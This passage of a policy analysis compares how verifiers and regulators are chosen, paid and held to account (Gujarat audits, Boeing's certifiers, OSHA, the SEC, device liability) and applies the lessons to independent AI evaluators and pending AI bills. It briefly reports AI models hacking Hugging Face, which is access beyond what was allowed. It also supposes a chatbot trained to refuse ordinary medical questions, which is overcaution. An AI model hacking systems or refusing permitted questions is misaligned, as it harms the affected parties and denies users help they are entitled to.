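The FTC changed its rules in 2025 to get more of that information. Each programme must now publish a list of the companies and services it has certified. It must also tell the FTC about complaints and disciplinary action, and explain every three years how it assesses its members. A public list makes false claims of membership easier to catch. The games company Miniclip claimed to belong to one programme for about four years after being expelled from it, according to an FTC case from 2020. The new rules still let companies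 choose and pay the programme that checks them.

### Boeing's certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' own engineers approve parts of a design on its behalf. These engineers know the aircraft better than officials do, and the FAA could not easily hire enough people to replace them. Airliners became much safer during the decades the FAA relied on them.

The FAA used to appoint these engineers itself and deal with them directly. Under a newer arrangement, which Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed them. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's certification unit, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45.

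Flight-control software on the 737 MAX, called MCAS, could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. It did so in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development without making sure that key FAA officials understood the change, and the FAA had delegated approval of the relevant safety assessment to Boeing's unit. In September 2020, the majority staff of the House transportation committee reported several cases in which Boeing's authorised engineers knew of safety concerns but did not pass them on to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the committee, 39 per cent of the authorised engineers who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

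Congress changed the system in December 2020 but did not abolish it. The FAA must now approve each engineer the company selects and give the engineers advisers at the agency whom they can contact directly. Managers who interfere with the engineers face penalties. The FAA must also examine the assumptions behind a new and critical design feature before delegating any review of that feature. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish an engineer through decisions about salaries or furloughs.

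The FAA has also varied how much it delegates. In 2019 it took over the final approval of each new MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of these approvals, with the two alternating weeks. This gives the FAA its own sample of aircraft to compare with the ones Boeing approves.

The crashes show that verifiers can have the necessary knowledge and still not report it because their careers depend on the firm, though two crashes can't show how often delegated certification fails. An outside AI evaluator with one large client could be in much the same position as Boeing's engineers.

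### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution had to get an annual environmental audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. Their experiment ran for two years and covered 473 factories, about half of which kept the old system.

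For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated about a fifth of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59 per cent actually did. More than half of the plants they passed should therefore have failed. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to choosing more honest auditors.

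The plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation among plants. The dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish, made the largest cuts.

An audit as bad as Gujarat's old one would encourage the wrong firms to apply for an exemption. In the earlier example, the audit had to fail the riskier developer more than 56 per cent of the time to prevent this. Gujarat's old auditors caught at most 7 of every 59 plants that broke the particulate limit, or 12 per cent. If the new system reduced false passes for particulates by the same 80 per cent, its auditors caught about 82 per cent of such plants.

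Because the researchers made all the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The results also depended on a regulator that could order a plant to close. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015.

### Rules for AI verifiers in California and Congress

California's SB 813 leaves the choice of verifier to the developer. In GovBuddy's copy of the enacted law, an IVO may charge the firm it assesses "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate IVOs, and must consider whether each applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the firms it assesses. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO that take account of problems such as misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest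 and cybersecurity lapses.

A ban on payment by results removes only the most direct incentive to pass a developer. Suppose an IVO charges a developer $2 million a year and expects to keep the work for five more years if the developer is satisfied. The developer pays the same fee for a pass or a fail, but a fail could cost the IVO $10 million in future fees.

SB 813 doesn't require the agency to assign IVOs to developers, pool their fees or repeat their tests. An ordinary auditor's work can also count as evidence in court, and a companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with its own standards for independence, according to CIO Dive.

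The FRONTIER Act would go further for the IVOs that assess the largest developers' safeguards. Under the U.S. House text, the Commerce Department could license an IVO only if it found that the IVO was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its assessment plan was adequate. The department would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be too dangerous. The IVO could keep its licence if it showed that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure happened because the developer did not make that correction.

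The developer would still choose its IVO. A separate auditor would check whether the developer follows its own safety framework, and the bill prohibits paying that auditor based on the audit's results. It also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. But it leaves the rules on IVOs' funding and conflicts of interest to the department.

An IVO would have to send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, which would limit the developer's chance to get unwelcome findings changed. The department could also order a second assessment to reproduce or validate the first. This is the closest that AI proposals have come to Gujarat's repeat checks, though officials would order a second assessment when they thought it necessary rather than at random.

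Such checks matter more because the bill's protection against lawsuits would leave the licence as the main thing an IVO could lose. Suppose officials repeated one assessment in five and always recognised a false pass. An IVO that gave a false pass to keep a client worth $10 million would have a 20 per cent chance of losing its licence, so honesty would be more profitable only if the licence were worth more than $50 million. An IVO with several large clients might value its licence that highly, but a small one would not.

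Officials would also find it harder than Gujarat's technicians did to recognise a false pass. A technician can measure a chimney's smoke again and compare the numbers, but an IVO has to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and honest assessors can differ on that. The department would need skilled staff to tell a dishonest assessment from a debatable one, but the bill authorises no money for the new office that would supervise IVOs.

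### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk to it within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators only if the payment did not depend on the result.

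However, evaluators would not need a licence. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that they could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". TRUSTe's record supports this prediction. BBBOnline's record suggests that some evaluators would be strict anyway, but developers would not have to hire them.

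The draft would also make the evaluator's judgement easy to set aside. To block a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would defer to neither the department nor the evaluator. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If that evaluator missed or downplayed a danger, officials might have no evidence to bring to court.

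Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. He promised to revise the section that overrides state laws and to make clear that states should keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators. The change would let states set the standards the federal draft lacks, but would not require them to. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled the draft better.

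The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's published position. In June, the company had called on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they had enough funding and access to models.

The table compares the three schemes with the system that worked in Gujarat.

| Feature | Gujarat experiment | SB 813 as enacted | FRONTIER Act (IVOs) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
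| Who chooses the verifier | Random assignment | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays | Central pool | Developer | Developer, under rules still to be written | Developer |
| Pay | Fixed fee, plus a reward for accuracy in the second year | Market rate; not tied to the result | Left to regulations | Not tied to the result |
| Repeat checks | Random sample of readings | None required | When the department orders them | None reported |
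| Who approves the verifier | State pollution regulator | State agency | Commerce Department | Verifier certifies itself |
| Who can remove it | State pollution regulator | State agency | Commerce Department | No licence to revoke |

None of the three schemes assigns verifiers at random or pays them from a central pool. A legislature could add both by charging developers a fee and drawing lots among the licensed IVOs. Even with only three IVOs, a developer could no longer pick the most lenient. Random assignment would be harder for AI than for auditors in Gujarat, who can sample a chimney without learning many secrets. An AI evaluator may need access to a developer's most valuable models, and each new evaluator with that access adds to the risk of a leak.

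### What METR's access cost

In August 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which examined how OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the models' actions and reasoning. METR disclosed that it took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. The analysis used a model from the same family as the models that carried out the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a California State Senate news item on Senator McNerney's website.

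METR could probably have paid for the credits itself, since it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the previous six months, but a smaller verifier could not have. METR depended on OpenAI more for access than for money. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and excluded its own planned remedies from the scope. It could also redact non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty. But it gave METR more transcripts when METR complained of gaps, and METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions.

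METR relies on good relations with AI companies, and its investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They acknowledged that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stood by the report's conclusions.

The FRONTIER Act would reduce this problem for the largest developers by requiring them to give their IVO the unredacted records it needs. They could redact the published report only for listed reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, and officials could review the redactions. An IVO would not have to worry about losing access halfway through an assessment, but the developer could still hire a different IVO next time.

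## What happens when inspectors step back?

A regulator with few inspectors has good reason to leave careful firms alone and focus on careless ones. This works only if officials can tell the two apart and careful firms stay careful once visits become rare. The most encouraging evidence comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

### Firms that report their own violations

Under its 1995 Audit Policy, the EPA reduces penalties for a firm that finds a violation itself, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. The EPA can waive the punitive part of the fine if the firm found the violation through a systematic audit, or cut that part by three-quarters if it didn't. It can still collect whatever the firm saved by breaking the rule, so a factory that saved $50,000 by running without a filter may have to pay $50,000. The policy excludes repeat violations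 and those that caused serious harm.

Firms that used the policy were inspected less, although the policy does not promise this. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators treated disclosure as a sign that a firm was policing itself well, and shifted enforcement away from firms that disclosed. *Should you turn yourself in?* reports that hazardous waste facilities that disclosed violations were also less likely to be inspected later, and that the reduction was larger for facilities with poor records.

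On average, the firms seem to have deserved the lighter scrutiny. Toffel and Short found that those that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance. Firms chose whether to disclose, so the policy may not have caused the improvement. A new plant manager, for example, might have decided to clean up anyway and disclosed old violations in the process. Either way, disclosure can help inspectors decide which plants to visit if it identifies those that are improving.

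The violations that firms disclosed are less encouraging. They were typically fairly minor, and more likely than those inspectors found to concern reporting, such as a late form. A firm could therefore earn goodwill by admitting to missing paperwork while keeping quiet about its emissions. Most of the firms that Toffel and Short studied probably didn't do this, since their environmental performance improved, but an inspector would be unwise to infer much from a single disclosure.

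In a 2010 paper, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel studied when American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to regulate themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement.

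These findings limit how far an agency can step back. The EPA scrutinized firms that disclosed less closely, but close scrutiny had helped make their promises reliable. It may also have led firms to disclose in the first place. *Should you turn yourself in?* found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose, though other research on the policy found no such link.

The Texas AI law's defence for firms that discover their own violations resembles the Audit Policy, but it doesn't expressly require the firm to fix the violation and has no rule for recovering what the firm saved by breaking the law. Firms can also cure a violation during the state's 60-day notice period, but Short and Toffel's results suggest that promises made under threat of a lawsuit are among the least reliable.

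### Workplaces exempt from routine visits

Since 1982, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has explicitly rewarded worksites approved for its Voluntary Protection Programs by exempting them from routine inspections. OSHA still visits after a death, a serious injury or a worker's complaint. *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the programs worked and where they failed.

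To join, a site needed a safety system that had been running for at least a year. Managers had to lead it and involve employees, look for hazards, control those they found, and train staff. The site could have no wilful violations in the previous three years, and its injury rate had to be below its industry's average. Three to five OSHA staff spent about four days checking this, sometimes with help from trained volunteers who worked at other approved sites. Sites at the top level, called Star, then had a review every three to five years and reported their injury rates annually.

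The conditions therefore included a process standard and an outcome standard, and OSHA checked both in person, which is more than most of the AI schemes would do.

OSHA officials told GAO that approved sites had injury rates about 50 per cent below their industries' averages. But a low rate was a condition of entry, so the figure would look good even if the programme did nothing. Small sites can also look safe by chance. If a workplace with 50 employees has a true rate of eight injuries a year per 100 workers, twice its industry's average, it should expect four injuries a year. But it has a 9 per cent chance of having no more than one in a year and appearing safer than average. Over three years, that chance falls to about 2 per cent. By 2008, 39 per cent of approved sites had 100 workers or fewer.

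The reported rates were also unreliable. GAO compared them with what OSHA's reviewers had recorded on site and found discrepancies at 35 per cent of the sampled sites that had data. One site reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7. Some employees said that managers used the programme's injury limits to pressure workers not to report injuries. OSHA commissioned Gallup to study the programme's effects, but only 34 per cent of sites completed the questionnaire and nobody checked their answers. GAO concluded that the study could not show whether the programme worked.

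The evidence is better on what workplaces lose when inspectors stay away. According to *OSHA Inspections* (2012), a summary of a field experiment by David Levine and Michael Toffel, injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent at randomly inspected companies compared with uninspected ones. Injury costs fell by 26 per cent, and the researchers found no evidence that complying with the rules cost the companies anything.

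That result can be evidence for exemptions as well as against them. Suppose two workplaces have 400 employees each, close to the average for approved sites. One has two injuries a year per 100 workers and the other has eight. If an inspection cuts injuries by 9.4 per cent at either, it prevents fewer than one a year at the safer site and three at the more dangerous one. Moving the inspector to the second site prevents about two more injuries a year, provided OSHA knows which site is more dangerous.

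In 2007, 12 per cent of the sites OSHA had approved had a three-year average injury rate above their industry's. One reported a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4. Another had also been above average in each of the previous four years but was still a Star site. OSHA's regional offices were supposed to make such sites reduce their rates, but its national office never checked that they had. In almost 80 per cent of the cases GAO examined, the regional offices had not obtained the approval they needed to see medical records, so they could not properly check the rates.

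The programme had meanwhile grown from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. OSHA's leaders set each region a target for new approvals, though several regional administrators said their limited resources would make further growth difficult. A recruitment target gives officials a reason to approve doubtful sites and little reason to remove them.

GAO also found that 32 people were killed at 30 approved sites between January 2003 and August 2008, and that OSHA had expelled none of the sites. Five left voluntarily, and OSHA put another five on probation for a year. It let 17 stay in the program until their next scheduled review, including one where workers had died in three separate incidents. The other three were still under investigation. OSHA let one site keep its Star status after finding ten violations related to a death, seven of them serious and one concerning its injury records.

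By a rough calculation from GAO's figures, approved sites had about one death a year per 100,000 workers, compared with nearly four nationally, so these deaths don't show that the sites were unusually dangerous. Much of that gap probably comes from selection, since farming, fishing and small building firms account for many American workplace deaths but few approved sites. But GAO found that OSHA could not reliably identify the sites that had become worse, and seldom acted when it did.

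Failing to expel violators weakens the incentive to maintain safety, even at a site that has never had a serious accident. Suppose a company values its status at $500,000 and could save $100,000 by neglecting safety. If officials notice the neglect half the time and always remove the status when they do, the company expects to lose $250,000, more than it would save. If they remove the status only one in five times they notice, the expected loss falls to $50,000, and the company gains by neglecting safety. In Harrington's model of inspections, the promise of lighter oversight encourages compliance only because firms that break the rules lose it.

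The U.S. Department of Labor responded to GAO's report by promising to fix the problems and evaluate the programme. In August 2009, when the programme was 27 years old, OSHA's acting head ordered the regions to change how they ran it, in a memo titled *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs* (Barab, 2009).

### A lighter capital rule for investment banks

In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities firms, let large investment banks' brokerage businesses calculate their capital with mathematical models instead of the standard rule. To qualify, the parent company had to accept SEC supervision of the whole group, including parts that no American regulator had overseen before. The SEC directly supervised five groups on these terms: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

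The SEC was overseeing more of each bank than before, so the inspectors had not stepped back in this case. It had relaxed a fixed rule and was relying instead on the judgement of a small staff. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), about 13 people monitored the banks, in teams of three for each firm, and another seven carried out inspections.

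Each bank had to keep capital of at least 10 per cent of its assets after weighting them for risk. It also needed enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a year without unsecured borrowing. A bank could meet the capital condition and still owe a great deal. If it had $30 billion of assets but counted them as $10 billion after risk weighting, it would need only $1 billion of capital. A fall of just over 3 per cent in the assets' value would wipe that out. The programme set no separate limit on total borrowing, and German banks' experience with their own risk models suggests that such weightings tend to be too low.

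Bear Stearns met both conditions but collapsed in March 2008. Lenders lost confidence in it and refused to lend even against good collateral, a possibility the liquidity rule had not allowed for. The inspector general found that SEC staff had known for years that the bank's holdings of mortgage securities were growing and exceeded its internal limits. The staff also knew that the bank had borrowed heavily and that its risk managers lacked expertise in mortgages, but they did not make it reduce its mortgage holdings or its debt. The SEC had also approved four of the five banks, including Bear Stearns, before it finished inspecting them.

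By late September 2008 Lehman had announced its bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to supervision by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The SEC ended the programme.

Lee Pickard, a former SEC official, blamed the 2004 rule change for the failures of Bear Stearns, Lehman and Merrill Lynch, according to The New York Sun. The change did lower the capital that the banks' brokerages needed, but the old rule probably wouldn't have kept Bear Stearns' total borrowing below $15 for every dollar of capital, the limit that critics often say the change abolished. The old rule let a brokerage choose a different test, based mainly on what its customers owed it, and neither test covered the parent company.

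The inspector general did not try to determine why Bear Stearns collapsed, and expressly made no claim of a direct link between the SEC's failings and the collapse. Closer supervision might have made the bank hold fewer mortgages without preventing a run on it. The report gives much stronger support to the narrower criticism that supervisors saw the danger and did not use their influence.

SEC chairman Christopher Cox gave another explanation in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008). He said that "voluntary regulation does not work", because banks could leave the programme at any time and the SEC had no specific legal authority over their parent companies. Cox had an obvious interest in blaming the law. Leaving would also have been expensive, since the banks wanted the capital treatment and faced restrictions in Europe unless an American agency supervised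 the whole group. But an official who pushed a bank too hard still risked losing all oversight of it.

Expulsion would have been even harder. It would have ended the SEC's supervision of the parent company and shown nervous lenders that the regulator no longer trusted the bank. The threat of expulsion was weak because carrying it out might have caused the failure it was meant to prevent.

### What AI regulators would still see

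Several AI schemes reduce official checks on firms that meet a condition. The table shows what officials would still learn under four of these schemes, and what they could do if a firm got worse.

| Scheme | What officials give up | How they could notice a decline | What the firm could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan for medical AI | A new submission for each planned update | Company records; reports of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | The right to keep selling a device changed outside the plan |
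| EU rule for low-risk uses | The high-risk duties | The provider's own assessment, on request | The exemption; a fine if it misclassified the system to avoid the duties |
| US approval of foreign data centres, as set up in 2024 | A licence for each chip shipment | On-site reviews and regular reports | Approved status |
| Texas sandbox | Some licences and approvals | Quarterly reports | Its place in the sandbox |

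None of these schemes requires visits to randomly chosen firms. Random visits are hard to prepare for, and they let a regulator estimate how many exempt firms are breaking the rules. If officials visited 30 of 300 exempt firms at random and found three breaking the rules, they could infer that the true share was probably between 2 and 27 per cent. Visits prompted by complaints can't provide even an estimate this wide, because they reveal little about firms where nobody complained. The EU rule relies heavily on such prompts.

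So few developers build the most advanced models that a regulator could visit them all. Officials could choose at random which records to read or which safety tests to repeat, so that a developer could not prepare only the parts it expected them to examine. If regulators approved compliance software, as O'Keefe and Frazier propose, officials could also repeat a random sample of the software's checks by hand.

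OSHA's three to five years between reviews would be far too long for AI, because a developer may release several new models in that time. The FRONTIER Act's six-monthly assessments of the largest developers would suit that pace better, but the bill provides no money for the office that would read them. The SEC's experience also shows that a regulator can receive plenty of warnings and still do nothing.

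In 2025 the Commerce Department announced that Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China would lose their status under the older export programme that the data centre scheme extended. This shows that the US government will withdraw a valuable status, but it did so because its policy had changed. A firm has less reason to spend money on meeting the conditions if it can lose its status while obeying all of them.

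Ball's plan for private governance has the opposite problem, because revoking a negligent governance body's licence would end the protection of every developer it had certified. OSHA hesitated to remove single worksites after deaths. A commission would probably hesitate much longer if its decision exposed several careful developers to lawsuits, and a governance body that expected this would have less reason to fear losing its licence. The threat would be more credible if the commission could remove one developer's protection, or suspend it for a few months, without affecting the others.

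## What is lost when liability is lifted?

Immunity makes a firm less careful only if the threat of lawsuits was making it careful before. In the worked example, the developer kept up the safety work that nobody checked only while it bore more than 60 per cent of the harm. Some of the best evidence on how real firms respond comes from medical devices, because American courts and regulators have changed device makers' exposure to lawsuits several times.

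In most product cases, a manufacturer can tell the jury that it obeyed the safety regulations, but the jury may decide that the regulations required too little. A regulatory compliance defence takes that decision away from the jury, and the claim fails because the manufacturer complied. A state legislature can enact such a defence. Congress can get much the same result through preemption, where federal law overrides conflicting state law, including the law under which most injured people sue.

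### A cleared pacemaker and an approved catheter

*Reassessing the Regulation of High Risk Medical Device Cases* (Rabin and Picard, 2019) recounts that before 1976, the US government dealt with unsafe medical devices only after they had gone on sale. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 introduced review before sale and barred states from imposing requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A damages award can amount to such a requirement, because a manufacturer that wants to avoid another award has to change its product.

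In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a failed pacemaker that the FDA had cleared through its 510(k) process. Clearance had established only that the pacemaker was equivalent to an older device, so her lawsuit didn't contradict any federal finding that it was safe.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst while a doctor was widening Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The catheter had been through premarket approval, the FDA's full review, and the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that this approval barred most claims under state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* lists strict liability and negligence in design, testing or labelling among the barred claims, to the extent that they demand more of the manufacturer than the FDA did. *Health Law* (2010), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics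 journal, reports Justice Kennedy's concern that juries would otherwise have to repeat a demanding review the FDA had already completed.

Supporters of the ruling add, fairly, that a jury sees the one patient a device injured and not the many it helped. But the FDA approves a device before anyone knows how it will perform in thousands of ordinary patients, while a jury may have years of evidence from its use.

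Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's own requirements, for example by making the catheter differently from the approved design, so the protection covers only what officials examined. A certificate for driving software would be comparable only if someone had tested that software in depth, and only until the developer changed it. An ISO 42001 certificate, which concerns how a company manages AI, would show even less about a product than the clearance in *Lohr* did.

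A thorough review doesn't always bring immunity. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over the warnings on a drug that the FDA had approved. Congress had written a clause overriding state requirements for medical devices but had never written one for prescription drugs.

### When device makers lost their protection

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) found that after the *Riegel* ruling, lawsuits over fully approved devices fell relative to those over high-risk devices that the FDA had only cleared. The paper used records of 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. It studied lawsuits and new products, not injuries, so the drop in lawsuits doesn't show whether approved devices became more dangerous.

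Galasso and Luo's other results suggest that lawsuits do make firms more careful. When a company faced mass litigation over a type of device, deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with devices of that type it introduced during the case than with its earlier ones. The share was lower still for devices introduced after the case ended. The companies were also more likely to file patents on safety improvements during the litigation. Galasso and Luo had no figures on how many patients used each device, so they could measure how serious the reported problems were but not how often patients came to harm.

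Litigation also delayed new products. A company's chance of submitting a new device of the type in dispute fell by about 40 per cent during litigation, which lasted about seven years on average. One likely reason is that a claimant may use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. Patients may therefore wait years for a safer device. But companies didn't slow down in other product areas, and new submissions recovered soon after the litigation ended.

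In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when manufacturers lost a compliance defence. In the 1990s, many makers of moderate-risk devices had substantial protection in court because the FDA had cleared their products. When the FDA moved a type of device, such as ventilator tubing, into the lowest risk class, manufacturers no longer needed clearance but lost the protection that came with it. Rogers compared these devices with similar ones whose status didn't change.

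After the safety review was dropped, reported hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71 per cent a year relative to the comparison devices. Deaths also seemed to fall, but the estimate is imprecise because each type of device averaged only one death every five years.

Two further results suggest that liability was the reason. First, the improvement was mostly among large firms. Small firms can escape a large award through bankruptcy, and the share of claims against them that ended in bankruptcy rose sharply. Second, in 2015 the FDA also dropped the review of another group of devices, whose makers had already lost the defence, and Rogers found no detectable change in the safety of those devices.

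These were mostly simple products with long histories, which limits what we can learn from them about AI. Rogers estimates that the serious share of reported problems fell only for device types that had been on the market for more than about 63 years, and tended to rise for newer ones. The results are therefore a reason to keep large AI developers liable, but they don't justify dropping outside tests of new models.

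Liability also depends on what injured people can find out. From 1999 to 2019 the FDA let makers of about 100 types of device report many problems in summaries that it kept out of its public database. It received 5.8 million reports this way and released them only after a news report exposed the programme in March 2019. Galasso and Luo found that companies with more published reports were more likely to face litigation, but that additional hidden reports made no difference. California's 2025 transparency act similarly keeps AI developers' incident reports out of public records and provides only for anonymised summaries. The state may learn a lot from those reports without making it easier for victims to sue, so an exemption from public disclosure could also weaken liability, even if the law on lawsuits stayed the same.

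### Michigan's immunity for drug makers

In 1995 Michigan passed Public Act 249, which generally barred injured patients from suing the maker or seller of a drug that the FDA had approved. The U.S. Supreme Court later declined to give drug makers similar protection. VanHuyse notes in *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate S.B. 410*, an analysis for the state's legislators, that the Michigan Supreme Court called the law "an absolute defense to a products liability claim". Patients who tried to avoid it by suing in other states failed.

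The law had an exception for companies that withheld required information from the FDA or misled it, but patients found the exception hard to use. Federal courts disagreed over whether a patient could prove the deception in court or had to wait for the FDA to find it. If patients had to wait, a company that deceived the FDA could keep its protection, because the agency might never find out.

Supporters of the immunity argued that experts at the FDA were better able than a local jury to decide whether a drug's benefits justified its risks. They also hoped to keep drug companies in the state. But in 2007 Pfizer announced that it would close its large research site in Ann Arbor, so immunity was not enough to keep that company there.

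Critics told a Senate committee that the immunity had kept residents and state attorneys general out of many national cases against drug makers, according to the Michigan Legislature's 2024 version of the same analysis. Michigan was by then the only state with such a law. Before the repeal, Bloomberg Law's *Michigan Pharma Shield Law Furthers Debate on FDA Preemption* (2023) reported warnings from lawyers and industry groups that courts would have to balance consumers' interests against the FDA's authority, though courts in the other 49 states were already doing so.

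The repeal passed with support from both parties. Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed it on 7 December 2023, and it took effect the following February. Drug makers kept some protection. According to *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity Provision*, a commentary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, they still have a rebuttable presumption that they are not liable, as well as caps on damages for losses such as pain and suffering.

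Michigan's law probably did little to make drugs more dangerous. The state has about 3 per cent of the American population, so a company selling a drug nationally could still be sued by roughly 97 per cent of its patients and had almost as much reason to make the drug safe as before. Michigan's patients benefited from the threat of lawsuits elsewhere, but those injured by a drug got no compensation.

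State immunity for AI developers could work the same way. Illinois, Maryland and Vermont, whose pending bills would block product liability suits, together have about 6 per cent of the US population. If all three passed their bills, the developer of a national chatbot would still have almost as much reason to be careful, but residents of those states would bear the losses from its mistakes. Deterrence would weaken with each state that followed. It could also weaken severely in a single state if the product was local, such as a driverless taxi service that operated only in Chicago.

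### Doctors whose patients cannot sue

The strongest evidence that lifting liability can be harmless comes from American military hospitals. Active-duty personnel treated by military doctors on a base could not sue for malpractice, but their relatives and military retirees could. Anyone treated at a civilian hospital could sue too. Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these differences to estimate how doctors behave when a patient has no legal claim.

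The researchers measured how much soldiers' treatment differed on and off base, then subtracted the same difference for patients who could sue in either place. This adjusts for soldiers being generally healthier than their relatives, and for base hospitals possibly treating patients differently from civilian ones for reasons unrelated to liability. They also studied what happened when the military closed base hospitals and sent soldiers to civilian ones, where soldiers gained the right to sue.

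NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), which summarises an earlier version of Frakes and Gruber's study, reports that the data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Both of the study's methods suggested that immunity reduced spending on hospital inpatients by about 5 per cent. Patients who could not sue had 22 per cent less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no sign that these patients were more likely to die or return to hospital, but did not regard this as conclusive.

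If the extra tests did nothing for patients, the threat of lawsuits was producing waste instead of safety. Similarly, an AI developer that fears lawsuits might train its chatbot to refuse ordinary medical questions. Refusing does the developer little harm, but it may leave a user who needed the answer worse off. A narrow exemption for careful medical answers might then do more good than harm.

Doctors are nevertheless a poor guide to how product makers would behave. Immunity removes one of a doctor's reasons to order wasteful care. Doctors usually don't pay for the extra scans they order, and the military doctors were mostly on salaries, so they gained little by doing less. A developer pays for its own safety testing and saves money by cutting it, so immunity removes one of its reasons to be careful.

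Doctors also meet the people they might hurt, and they answer to licensing boards and colleagues even when nobody can sue. The developer of the driving software will never meet the pedestrian, and no licensing board can stop its engineers from working. A mistake in a model can reach millions of people on the day of its release, whereas a careless doctor injures patients one at a time.

### Ohio's defence for firms that lose data

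Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is one of the closest existing models for the AI defences, because it rewards a firm for following a voluntary framework. When hackers steal personal information and the victims sue in tort, alleging poor security, the firm has an affirmative defence if it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or the ISO 27000 standards. The programme can suit the firm's size and the sensitivity of its data. The firm has a year to conform to any revision of the framework.

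Other states have copied the idea, though some changed the reward. Utah adopted a similar defence in 2021 and Iowa in 2023. In 2021 Connecticut protected firms only from punitive damages, and Texas did the same in 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a broader bill in 2024, objecting that it would encourage firms to do the minimum.

Utah's law addresses one of the California committee's concerns about SB 813. A firm loses the defence if it knew of a specific threat, failed to deal with it in a reasonable time and then suffered a breach because of it. But an assessment carried out to improve security does not count as knowledge of a threat, so a firm doesn't endanger its defence just by looking for weaknesses. The fleet company would lose its protection under such a rule if safety problems had shown up on the road, though it might argue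 that problems found in a planned safety review didn't count.

There is very little evidence on whether these laws work. Ohio doesn't ask firms to register, so nobody knows how many adopted a programme because of the defence. No published study appears to compare breaches in Ohio with those in similar states, and the defence does not seem to have decided any prominent court case.

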